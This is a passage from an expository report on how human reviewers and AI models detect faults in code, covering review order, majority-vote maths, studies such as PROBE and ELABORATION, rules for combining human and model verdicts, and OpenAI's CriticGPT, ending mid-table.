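Some developers recommend reading a change's tests before its main code, because tests can show what the code is supposed to do. In principle, this should help a reviewer keep the requirements in mind. Spadini and colleagues tried this order with 92 developers, who reviewed changes to a version of the game Pac-Man. The researchers planted most of the bugs, including mistakes in boundary checks and corner cases, and put some of them in the tests.

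| Order | Bugs found in main code | Bugs found in tests | Maintainability issues found in main code | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 40% | 8% | 7 min 11 s |
| Main code first | 33% | 17% | 21% | 6 min 27 s |
| Main code only | 28% | not shown | 18% | 5 min 29 s |

Reviewers who read the tests first found more than twice the share of test bugs, but fewer maintainability issues in the main code. Starting with the tests made no statistically significant difference to how many main-code bugs they found or how long they took. In every condition, reviewers missed at least two-thirds of the main-code bugs.

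The tests in this experiment contained errors, which made them a less reliable guide to the requirements. Good tests might have helped more, but a test can only remind the reviewer of the word "positive" if its author remembered it. If the same person wrote the code and the tests, both may contain the same mistake.

There is little evidence that reviewers catch many more forgotten requirements by writing tests than by reading them. Spadini and colleagues cite an experiment by Winkler and colleagues in which writing tests during an inspection brought neither large gains nor large losses.

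An existing comment can also remind reviewers what to look for. In *Primers or Reminders?*, some reviewers saw an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug. If the bug was of a type that people don't normally consider, they became more likely to find another bug of the same type, and no less likely to find bugs of other types. A comment about a type that reviewers already look for didn't have this effect. One person's discovery can therefore help the next reviewer, but only if reviewers see each other's comments, and annotators who label data usually work separately.

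People may review code differently when AI wrote it. The faults in these experiments came from human programmers or from the researchers, and some of the programs contained more faults than usual so that there would be enough to measure. Models wrote the wrong programs in Liu and colleagues' study, but that study recorded only the developers' votes and confidence. Reviewers might check AI-written code more carefully if they distrust it, or accept it more quickly if they find it tidy and conventional.

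### When a majority vote fails

Teams that collect labels often ask three people and take the majority verdict. This corrects occasional lapses, but only if most people would have noticed the fault. If each reviewer finds it with probability *p* and they work independently, the chance that at least two of the three find it is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

This is higher than *p* when *p* is above one half and lower when it is below. The detection rates from Braz and colleagues' two experiments give these results:

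| Fault | One reviewer finds it | At least two of three find it | At least one of three finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 72% | 96% |
| Corner-case bug | 52% | 53% | 89% |
| Missing quantity check | 21% | 12% | 51% |
| Password in the log, no instructions | 3% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Password in the log, told to focus on security | 46% | 45% | 85% |

A majority vote of three reviewers is less likely to catch the missing quantity check than a single reviewer is. With five reviewers, the chance that a majority finds it drops to about 7%. Adding reviewers makes the wrong label more likely because most of them miss this fault.

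Reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. In 49% of panels of three, all three reviewers would overlook the missing check and agree that the program is correct. Someone who looked only at the votes would think these labels were the most reliable in the collection. Reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer when they all skip the same word in a task. This may have happened with the lower-case letters, where all three developers voted for the wrong program.

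A majority vote can catch fewer faulty programs than a single reviewer, even when reviewers catch more than half of them on average. Suppose that half the faulty programs in a collection have obvious faults, which each reviewer finds 95% of the time, and the other half have faults like the missing check, which each finds 21% of the time. A single reviewer then catches 58% of the faulty programs, while a majority of three catches 55%. The majority catches almost all the obvious faults but misses more of the difficult ones than a single reviewer does. If each reviewer had a 58% chance of finding every fault, the majority would have caught 62%.

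One alternative is to reject a program when any of the three reviewers objects. That would catch about half of the missing checks instead of 12%, but it would also reject more correct programs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one correct program in ten, this rule rejects 27% of correct programs, compared with 3% under majority vote. It therefore makes sense for the panel to check a lone objection before deciding whether to reject the program. If one reviewer points out that Program A ignores the word "positive", the other two can settle the matter by rereading the task.

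Giving the reviewers different jobs may also help. Older research on code inspection developed *perspective-based reading*, in which inspectors with different skills examine different aspects of a program. For the averaging task, one person could compare the code with each word of the description while another looks for lists that might break it. But a majority vote would defeat the purpose, because the only person looking for a particular fault could be outvoted two to one.

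## Which faults people and models find in the same software

Most of the studies so far tested people and models on different material. If human reviewers miss an unchecked quantity in a vacation form and a model misses a defect in a Django patch, the difference may be due to the software as much as to who reviewed it. A better comparison gives people and models the same code and sorts the faults each group finds by type.

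### Bugs that maintainers fixed and bugs that agents reported

The largest comparison of this kind, *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), uses the repair history of 20 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The researchers took each project's code as it stood on 1 January 2025. They then had language models go through 13,254 changes from the next 18 months, pick out those that corrected a program's behaviour and describe each bug. They kept the 2,457 bugs that were already in the code on the starting date. When they checked 100 of these by hand, they rejected 12.

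Paina and colleagues then gave the old code to coding agents, which are language models that can open files and run commands, and asked them to report every bug. The agents had no internet access and could not see the projects' history. When Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna audited a whole project in one session, each reported fewer than 100 bugs across all 20 projects. The researchers therefore split the code into 740 parts and ran a separate session for each.

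An agent and a maintainer rarely describe a bug in the same words, so matching their bug lists took two steps. First, a filter discarded pairs of bugs that had little in common in location, wording or code. Gemini 3.5 Flash then read the remaining pairs and decided whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. On material with 67 expert-confirmed matches, 98.8% of the matches it declared were correct, and it found 97.6% of the true matches.

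GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, more than any other agent. Across the 20 projects, at most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched a fixed bug.

Most of the other reports seem to describe real bugs. Paina and colleagues had a panel of models check 900 reports, 100 from each of nine agents. Two models judged each report and tried to write a demonstration that triggered the bug. If they disagreed, two stronger models took over. Excluding inconclusive cases, the panel confirmed 96% of the reports that matched a fixed bug and 84% of those that didn't. The rate varied by agent, from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

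One of the researchers also graded 180 of these reports without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher was unsure about 43 and judged 75% of the other 137 to be real bugs, while the panel confirmed 86% of those it decided among the 180. The two agreed on 93% of the reports that both decided, and in all nine disagreements the panel accepted a bug that the researcher rejected. The panel may be somewhat generous, but even the lower figure means that agents found many real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed.

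### The types of bug on each side

To compare the two lists by type, Paina and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 draw up categories from a mixed sample of maintainers' and agents' bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 then assigned every bug to one of them. The final list has 33 types in six families. Adding up the published shares within each family gives these totals, where the figures for agents are averages over 14 combinations of model and effort:

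| Family | Example | Bugs maintainers fixed | Bugs agents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cases | No check for an empty list | 49% | 39% |
| Wrong expressions and calculations | `>=` instead of `>` | 13% | 26% |
| Wrong references and declarations | A function's declared input type is wrong | 15% | 10% |
| State and shared data | A counter keeps its value from the last run | 7% | 12% |
| Order of steps, timing and error handling | The code uses a value before preparing it | 11% | 10% |
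| Security, speed and installation | No limit on the size of an upload | 5% | 2% |

The family of missing cases hides a sharp split, which shows up in the single types. These are the five that agents reported most disproportionately and the five that they most neglected:

| Type of bug | Bugs maintainers fixed | Bugs agents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
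| Unhandled degenerate value | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Incorrect text-matching pattern | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| State not reset or restored | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Code reads the wrong data | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Incorrect type declaration in the public interface | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Advertised feature that doesn't work | 4.7% | 2.6% |
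| Wrong entry in a lookup table | 4.2% | 2.6% |

A *degenerate value* is a legal input at the extreme, such as zero or an empty list. Program B's crash on a list with no positive numbers is an example. Program B would also have a missing branch if the project's manual said that the averaging function also accepts numbers stored as text, such as "4". It would crash on them, because Python can't compare text with zero. Any competent programmer could think of the empty list by looking at the division in Program B, but nobody would think of "4" as text without knowing the manual or hearing from a user who had tried it.

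### What this does to "models miss edge cases"

Degenerate values make up a larger share of the agents' reports than of the maintainers' fixes, which suggests that edge cases are not a particular weakness of models. The same is true of a related type of fault, in which code treats a meaningful zero or an empty text as a missing value. This type accounts for 2.6% of the agents' reports and 1.1% of the fixes.

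Missing branches, missing table entries and advertised features that don't work are all cases where software fails to support something it should. Together they account for 28% of the maintainers' fixes and 11% of the agents' reports. They are closer to broken requirements than to edge cases, although the requirements may be scattered across a manual, an interface and users' habits. This pattern is nearly the opposite of the slogan, but it fits the original description by Liu and colleagues, in which models focus on fragments of a program and overlook the whole.

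A type of bug can make up a large share of agents' reports even if agents miss most bugs of that type. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times. For each of 28 common types, they compared the share of one run's bugs that another run also found with the share of the maintainers' bugs that a run found. The first share was at least 2.9 times the second for every type. Since the first can't exceed 100%, the second can't exceed about 34%. A typical run of Luna therefore missed roughly two-thirds or more of the degenerate-value bugs that maintainers fixed. Models do miss many edge cases, but PROBE contradicts the idea that, compared with people, they miss edge cases more than other bugs.

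Two studies that did not compare models with people also suggest that models are relatively good at the familiar kinds of edge case. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection in Python* (2026), two small models did best on faulty checks for `None`, Python's marker for "no value", with an accuracy of about 60%. Their accuracy on complex bugs, including those that involve several interacting components, was 21.7% and 16.7%. A missing check for `None` looks much the same in any program, so a model can recognise it without understanding the project. *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026) had a model search code that no test had run, and found the method promising for faults at the boundaries of the allowed input.

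The agents in PROBE also tended to miss the same bugs. Another model found a maintainer's bug 5% of the time when all nine Luna runs had missed it, and 87% of the time when all nine had found it. If only a bug's type affected whether models found it, both figures would be between 12% and 17%. *Error overlap*, which is how often two judges are wrong on the same item compared with chance, is high here even between models from different companies.

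### Why a list of fixes is not a list of what people notice

Nobody asked the maintainers to read the code and name its faults. They fixed what came to their attention over 18 months, often with the help of people who used the software. Someone who needs an unsupported input will run into an error and complain. If nobody ever passes an empty list to a certain function, nobody complains, and the fault can stay for years. Some of the difference between the two lists may therefore be between using software and reading it. The circumstances in which bugs appear point the same way:

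| What it takes to see the bug | Bugs maintainers fixed | Bugs agents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| A specific input | 74.3% | 83.9% |
| A specific platform, version or other environment | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| A person looking at the output or using the interface | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Timing, simultaneous use or heavy load | 6.8% | 4.6% |

The agents could run the code, but they mostly inspected it. They had no community of users on different machines and no one to notice that a chart looked wrong. These conditions can't fully explain the difference, because most bugs on both lists need only a specific input to trigger them. The specific-input category also combines edge cases with unusual but supported inputs, so it doesn't separate the two halves of the slogan.

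Maintainers may also know about a bug and leave it. Paina and colleagues argue that the fixes reflect priorities, because if maintainers had only run out of time, the fixed and unfixed bugs would be of similar types. But the maintainers could have missed the empty list, or noticed it and decided it didn't matter. The same uncertainty applied to the defects that Claude 5.5 reviewers named in Django patches and then accepted.

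Every bug present in the code on the starting date had already survived the project's own reviews and tests. Maintainers who catch most empty-list faults before release have few left to fix afterwards, so a low share of such fixes could be a sign of skill. But the maintainers still missed some. On average, an agent reported 674 degenerate-value bugs, about three times as many as the maintainers fixed, and most of the reports that the panel checked were real.

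Knowledge of the project probably helps people find faults more than anything in the code does. The agents received Claude Opus 5's description of each project's purpose, public interface and supported inputs, but a maintainer who has answered users' questions for years knows far more about what those users expect.

Part of the apparent difference between people and agents may also be a difference between sqlglot and the other projects, because Paina and colleagues pooled all the projects when they compared types of fault. Sqlglot, a SQL parser, supplied 512 of the 2,457 fixed bugs, or 21%. Sol's results at high effort imply that it made about 320 reports on sqlglot, or about 4% of its total, if each match links one report to one bug. A parser has to handle many forms of the same language, so missing branches are a likely fault. Comparing the types within each project would show how much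 of the difference comes from the mix of projects.

### Errors left after debugging

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELABORATION*, had a model and people work on the same faulty programs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote solutions to 300 programming-contest problems that had appeared after its training data ended. It then revised them using error messages and comments from another model, o1-mini, a process that the researchers call automatic debugging. Five graduate students in computer science also took part. They described errors in words, and GPT-4 Turbo revised the code, for up to ten rounds. Afterwards, experienced contest programmers counted the errors at each stage:

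| Type of error | Original programs | After automatic debugging | After human debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: an essential step is missing | 142 | 99 | 55 |
| Wrong overall direction | 87 | 33 | 12 |
| Wrong condition or loop | 58 | 46 | 30 |
| Wrong calculation or comparison | 23 | 25 | 4 |
| Wrong variable or function | 17 | 16 | 3 |
| Too slow or uses too much memory | 23 | 20 | 19 |
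| Faults of form, such as a missing import | 33 | 10 | 1 |

The students seem to have started from the programs that automatic debugging had left, because 38% of the programs were correct at that point in both sets of results. It is therefore fair to compare the share of errors that each stage removed. Automatic debugging removed 43 of the 142 incomplete errors, or 30%. The students removed 44 of the remaining 99, or 44%, even though automatic debugging had presumably removed the easier ones.

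Their lead was much larger on some local faults. They removed 21 of 25 calculation errors, whereas automatic debugging had increased the number of such errors by two. They also removed 13 of 16 wrong references, while automatic debugging removed one of 17. In PROBE, by contrast, agents reported wrong arithmetic and comparisons more often than any other kind of fault. The models in PROBE are about two years newer, which may explain some of this difference. A model could also find many calculation errors in a large project and still fail to correct them in a difficult algorithm.

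The students saw all the test cases and error messages, and they could search the internet and consult the researchers' collection, which includes correct solutions. Their success shows how much well-equipped people added to the work of two older models, but not how they would do by only reading the code. Of the errors the students pointed out, 81% were real, compared with 23% for automatic debugging. The students found 71% of the real errors, and automatic debugging found 40%.

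The label "incomplete" doesn't reliably show whether people or models forget requirements, because it could apply both to a program that breaks a stated requirement and to one that fails on an edge case.

Other results from the same study suggest that the models understood the tasks but had trouble with later steps. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the requirements were 98% accurate on easy problems and 91% on hard ones, but its accuracy in choosing a suitable algorithm fell from 82% to 48%. Another model, o1-mini, did the grading, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. A model can also summarize the requirements correctly and still depart from them when writing or checking the code.

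### What reviewers comment on

Code review is a comparison closer to everyday work, because people and review tools can comment on the same proposed change. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned 234 comments by human reviewers on 184 changes into tests, each of which passes only when the issue raised in the comment has been resolved. Four review tools then commented on the same changes, and a coding agent revised the code using their comments. When the agent used a single tool's comments, the revised code passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, depending on the tool. For 41.5% of the tests, at least one tool's comments led to code that passed.

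Human reviewers score 100% because the tests come from their own comments, and nobody tested how many of the tools' points they had missed. The reviewers evidently missed some useful ones, since two annotators judged 84% of a sample of 92 tool comments to be useful.

Two of the examples show why the scores are hard to convert into types of fault. A human reviewer pointed out that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash on the malformed input `[1]`. The tool Codex found the same edge case and also flagged the empty list. In another change, a reviewer wanted to replace a text field limited to 200 characters with one that had no fixed limit. Claude Code flagged the limit too, but recommended 400 characters, so the revised code failed the test. The benchmark counts this as a miss, although the tool identified the problem and proposed a weaker fix.

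Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found only small differences in the defects that people and agents raise. They examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, using a language model to sort the comments. When they divided defects and improvements into finer types, they found four small but statistically significant differences from ordinary human review, all involving code that agents had written. On code written by people, human and AI reviewers raised much the same kinds of defect.

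Human reviewers and agents differed more in what they did besides finding faults. Over 95% of the agents' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments tried to understand the change, for example by asking why someone was removing a piece of code. Such a question doesn't identify a fault, but the answer may reveal an unwritten requirement. Developers also adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from agents, which again suggests that a remark can be valid without being what the developers want for the project.

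The gap is far wider for text that nobody can run. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the prose files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Three AI review products were given the whole project but found only 1.3%, 3.2% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. Very short dismissals explain part of this result, as they made up almost a third of the reviews by Codex, the lowest scorer. In ordinary reviews of such files, missing content made up 24.6% of the concerns in human comments and 5.4% of those in AI comments, while structure and formatting made up 2.8% and 19.0%, respectively. These percentages don't measure how often models miss faults in code, but they fit the view that people contribute most where a judgement depends on what a project needs.

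### Comparing the studies

In the last column of the table below, "original" means the description by Liu and colleagues, and "neither" means the result supports neither that description nor the slogan. The types listed under each side are those it found, removed or raised less often than the other side did.

| Study and material | Judges and tools | Weaker side: models | Weaker side: people | Version it supports |
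|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: three pairs of short programs | Developers, who could run code; models, which could only read | The word "shortest" in the task | A rule about which letters count | Mixed |
| Paina and colleagues: 20 open-source projects | Maintainers, over 18 months of use; agents, which could run code | Supported inputs, lookup tables, public interface | Wrong comparisons, degenerate values | Original |
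| Yang, Liu and colleagues: contest programs | Students, with tests and solutions; models, with error messages | Missing steps, calculations, wrong references | None clearly | Neither |
| Zhang and colleagues: proposed code changes | Human reviewers; four review tools | Most issues that people raised | Not measured | Neither |
| Zhong and colleagues: review comments | Human reviewers; AI agents | Questions about intent | No large difference in defects | Neither |
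| Yang, He and Zhou: instruction files, which are prose | Human reviewers; AI reviewers, with the whole project in the benchmark | Missing content, factual errors | Formatting, consistency | Neither, as it isn't about code |

None of these studies supports the slogan as a whole. PROBE supports the original description best, but it sorts bugs by their cause in the code, not by whether an unusual input reveals them or whether they break a stated requirement. In the averaging task, `n >= 0` is a wrong comparison under PROBE's definitions, although it matters only when the list contains a zero. Program A breaks a plain requirement, but it might count as reading the wrong data, because it averages the full list instead of the selected numbers. Agents reported both types disproportionately often. It would therefore be too simple to claim the opposite of the slogan, that models find edge cases and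 miss requirements.

The difference may depend on whether finding a fault requires knowledge of the particular project. Empty lists and off-by-one comparisons are well-known sources of bugs, and models have seen many examples of them. But whether a function should accept numbers stored as text depends on the project. This would explain why agents found many degenerate values but few missing branches, although both are omissions.

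A direct test would plant broken requirements and edge-case faults in programs unfamiliar to both the people and the models. For each type of fault, the task description would mention it in some trials and not in others. People and models would get the same description, the same tools and a similar limit on effort. They would also have to record every fault they noticed, including those they chose to ignore, because a list of fixes or rejections leaves those out.

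## When a person and a model together judge better than either

People and models notice different faults in the same code, so using both as reviewers should catch more faults than using either alone. How many more depends on how often both are wrong about the same program, and on whether anyone can tell which is right when they disagree.

### How often both are wrong

Suppose a person and a model each pick the better program from the same set of pairs. The person is wrong with probability *h* and the model with probability *m*. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on a share *hm* of the pairs. In practice some faults are hard for everyone, so the share is usually higher. The correlation φ (phi) measures this error overlap. It is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated, and it rises as more of them fall on the same pairs. The probability that both are wrong is

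*hm* + φ√(*h*(1 − *h*)*m*(1 − *m*))

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the developers fell short of a perfect score by *h* = 0.151 and Llama by *m* = 0.311. These rates are only illustrative, because they count an undecided pair as half an error and the human rate comes from a panel of three. Any value of φ is also an assumption, since the scores don't show which pairs both the developers and Llama got wrong.

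If φ is 0, both are wrong on 0.151 × 0.311 = 4.7% of the pairs. With two programs to choose from, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 15.1 + 31.1 − 2 × 4.7 = 36.8% of the pairs. They agree on the other 63.2%. Of these agreed labels, 4.7 ÷ 63.2 = 7.4% are wrong, about half the person's own error rate. The same steps give the other rows:

| φ | Both wrong | Disagree | Agreed labels that are wrong | Pairs that at least one gets right |
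|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 36.8% | 7.4% | 95.3% |
| 0.3 | 9.7% | 26.9% | 13.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.41 | 11.5% | 23.2% | 15.0% | 88.5% |

At φ = 0.3, a verdict that the person and the model agree on is little better than the person's verdict alone, and at 0.41 it is no better. The two also agree more often as φ rises, so a team that tracked only the rate of agreement would think its labels were improving.

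The overlap of 0.41 between a person and a model comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, who collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts and spotting deception or unsafe plans, so the figure may not hold for code. Two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, overlapped more, at 0.60, so on these tasks a person complemented a model better than another model did.

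*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) partly measures this for code. It collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects, each with the change that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half, which were reported later. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its five most important comments.

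Reviewers and the agent together found 82.1% of the bugs. The agent found 71.9% on its own, and the reviewers found 50%, a figure fixed by how the team built the collection. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 86% together. The difference corresponds to a correlation (φ) of about 0.17 between their misses, so they missed the same bugs somewhat more often than they would have by chance. This result covers only missed bugs, because the collection has no correct changes on which to count false rejections. The collection also leaves out bugs that no person has reported, so the agent may add more than these figures suggest.

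### Rules for combining two verdicts

When a person and a model judge the same program, the simplest rules are to reject it if either objects or to reject it only if both do. A team can also ask a second person to settle disagreements. To compare these rules using invented rates, suppose the first person accepts 40% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones, while the model accepts 30% of wrong programs and rejects 20% of correct ones. Suppose also that the second person is as accurate on disputed programs as the first is on programs in general.

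| Rule | False acceptance, φ = 0 | False rejection, φ = 0 | False acceptance, φ = 0.3 | False rejection, φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Model alone | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Reject if either objects | 12% | 28% | 19% | 24% |
| Reject only if both object | 58% | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Another person settles disagreements | 30% | 5% | 32% | 7% |

Rejecting a program when either judge objects prevents most false acceptances, but it combines both judges' false rejections. Rejecting only when both object reduces false rejections, but here it accepts more wrong programs than either judge would alone. The economists Sah and Stiglitz described the same trade-off in how organisations approve projects. They called an organisation in which everyone must approve a project a *hierarchy*, and one in which a single approval is enough a *polyarchy*. Which is better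 depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Neither rule works for choosing the better of two programs, because a disagreement then means only that each judge prefers a different program.

Asking another person reduces false rejections without letting more wrong programs through than the person alone would. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, worked out when this pays. If a person is right with probability *p* and the model with probability *q*, and all errors are independent, the final verdict is right with probability

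*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *pq*(1 − *p*)

The three terms cover the cases where the person and the model are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the model is right and the tiebreaker agrees. The procedure needs one person for every item and a second to break the tie when the first person and the model disagree. If people and the model are equally accurate, the procedure is exactly as accurate as a vote among three people in which the third votes only to break a tie, and it uses one fewer person per item.

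With the rates from Liu and colleagues, *p* is 0.849 and *q* is 0.689. The procedure is right on 89.7% of pairs and needs an average of 1.37 people. A three-person vote would be right on 93.8%, because the model is less accurate than a person, but would need an average of 2.26 people. At φ = 0.3, the procedure's accuracy falls to 86.3%, barely above the 84.9% of one person alone, even if the tiebreaker does as well on disputed pairs as on any others. A tiebreaker who tends to make the same mistakes as the original reviewer would add even less.

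Berger and colleagues also tried the procedure on six collections of real decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and forecasts. None involved code. The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. In all six, however, the machine alone was more accurate than the procedure. A team whose model is clearly the better judge may lose accuracy by letting people overrule it, although the team may still want a person to be accountable for the decision.

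### Dividing the work by type of fault

A team could also trust each judge on the faults it handles best. Suppose half of the wrong programs have faults that only someone who knows the project would expect. The person finds 80% of these and the model 40%. The other half fail on degenerate values, where the figures are the other way round. Each judge also objects to 10% of the correct programs, making each kind of complaint equally often. If their errors are otherwise independent, the rules compare as follows:

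| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Either judge alone | 40% | 10% |
| Reject if either objects | 12% | 19% |
| Listen to each judge only on its stronger type | 20% | 10% |

Dividing the work halves the false acceptances without adding false rejections. Nobody knows in advance what kind of fault a program has, but a judge who objects to it names one, so a team can apply the rule to objections. For this to work, judges must give reasons instead of just voting.

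Combining a person and a model well also requires reliable knowledge of their strengths. In the collection by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers did relatively better than agents on maintainability problems, and relatively worse on severe bugs and on bugs that make software unreliable. Agents were much better at finding bugs visible in the changed lines than bugs that required knowledge of other files or of the project. On a large company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines, the agents' detection rate fell by up to 25.5 percentage points.

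Such a division of labour may not stay valid for long. Between February and July 2026, the share of bugs that the newest Claude Opus model caught rose from 47.7% to 71.9%, and it improved more on some types of change than on others. A team that had divided the types of fault between people and the model in February would have had to repeat its measurements in July.

### Knowing whom to believe

When a person and a model make different errors, combining their judgments helps only if someone can tell which of them is right in a given case. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and committees of three people on 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0%. The researchers tried to get closer to that figure with rules based on confidence, such as taking the more confident answer or asking people only when the model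 was unsure. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and judges, even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better judge throughout.

Confidence was a weak sign that an answer was right. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement within the human committee was a weaker sign, at 64%.

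A model's confidence helps in some settings. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that for checking facts, choosing between human and AI ratings by the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, used confidence to decide which software items a model could label in place of a person. When the task was to judge whether a piece of code matched its summary, a model could label half of one annotator's items, chosen by its confidence, without significantly changing how well the annotators agreed. This doesn't show that the labels were correct. Later work has trained systems to decide which preference pairs to send to people, again so that human time goes where it matters most.

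Combining several models runs into the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol merge its own reviews with those of two other models into one list. The merged review identified 66.8% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, compared with 65.6% for Sol alone and 70.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the other two models, alone. Sol evidently dropped some of the correct comments it received or ranked them too low.

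### Settling a dispute by running the code

Code has an advantage over many other things that people and models judge: anyone can run it. That often settles a dispute without anyone having to decide which judge is more trustworthy. It takes three steps:

1. turn the objection into a specific input;
2. run the program on that input;
3. compare the result with what the task requires.

Here are four objections to programs for the revised averaging task, which asks for zero when a list has no positive numbers:

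| Objection | Input | Result | What the task requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Program C divides by zero" | −1, −2 | 0 | 0 | The objection fails |
| "Program A averages all the numbers" | 4, 8, −3 | 3 | 6 | The objection stands |
| "Program C should ignore words" | 4, "pear" | An error | Not stated | Someone has to decide what the task covers |
| "Program C is hard to read" | None | None | Not stated | Running the code doesn't help |

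A person and a model don't need to be equally good at each step. A model can write an input to test an objection and run the program on it in seconds, even if a person raised the objection. The person may be the only one who knows whether the program will ever receive words as input. Jin and Chen's filter, which runs a program alongside the model's proposed fix, automates part of this procedure.

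Choosing between two programs also requires an input on which they behave differently, and the list 4, 8 isn't such an input for Programs A and B. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, state the general condition that evidence must be independent of the answer under review and must differ between the two candidates.

The researchers tested a system that meets neither condition reliably. One agent assesses each program, another turns that assessment into claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the original reasoning. The system does not run the code. Small Qwen3 models played all the roles in about 2,000 comparisons. On CodeJudgeBench, the system chose the correct program in 20.7% of comparisons, while the same models were right 73.4% of the time when asked directly. The system mostly declared ties. In 76.6% of comparisons it had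 generated the same questions about both programs, and the checker accepted 80.7% of the claims it saw. Withholding a verdict wherever the questions were identical removed some of the uninformative verdicts, but raised accuracy on the remaining half only to 36.9%.

### What models gained from running code

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave model judges a tool that writes tests for each program, runs them and reports a conclusion. They tested the judges on 310 difficult contest problems, each with a published solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. The tool raised the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge with a detailed prompt from 38% to 72%, and that of a simpler GPT-3.5 judge from 31% to 71%.

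Without the tool, the judges scored below the 50% that guessing would have given, so they favoured the wrong programs. They may have preferred GPT-4's style, since people wrote the correct programs. Part of the gain therefore comes from removing a bias, but judges with the tool also scored about 22 points above guessing. These models are now old, but the result shows that running code can correct a preference for how a program looks.

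The judges still chose the wrong program in more than a quarter of the pairs. A model that writes its own tests must work out the expected outputs, and Chen and colleagues found that it often gets them wrong. On easy programs, where the strongest judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tool reduced accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running code added noise where there was little left to improve. A team could avoid this by running code only when the judges disagree or someone raises a specific objection.

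Agents often don't run code even when they can. In the study by Yang and colleagues, they spent 75% of their steps reading and searching and 8% running code. Claude Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often, and by doing so found a few bugs that others missed. In one case it installed the necessary software and built a small test to prove that a file was missing from the finished program.

Because the agents didn't run the code, misleading descriptions could fool them. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a comment and the author's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition didn't do it, but every model approved it. Running the code on one well-chosen input might have exposed the mismatch.

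Running code can't make up for a missing requirement. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed five short functions, each with one planted bug, without a specification. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much each bug involved rules specific to the field. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate or similar value between known points. All five reviews raised the order of the data as a possible problem, then declared the function correct. Running it would have produced a plausible number that only someone who knew the right method could have recognized as wrong. Using four models from three families did not remove the problem.

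### OpenAI's critic

A team can show the model's objections to the person before the person decides, rather than combining their finished verdicts. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test of this approach. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on faults in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described them and then rated several critiques of it. Because they knew of at least one bug in each program, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

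For comparison, other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed code themselves. They could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to shorter human reviews, but also to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. On code with natural mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time.

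The models also reported many more imaginary bugs and raised more trivial points than people did. Finding real bugs and reporting imaginary ones went together, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include each kind.

| Who wrote the critique | Real problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial points |
|---|---|---|
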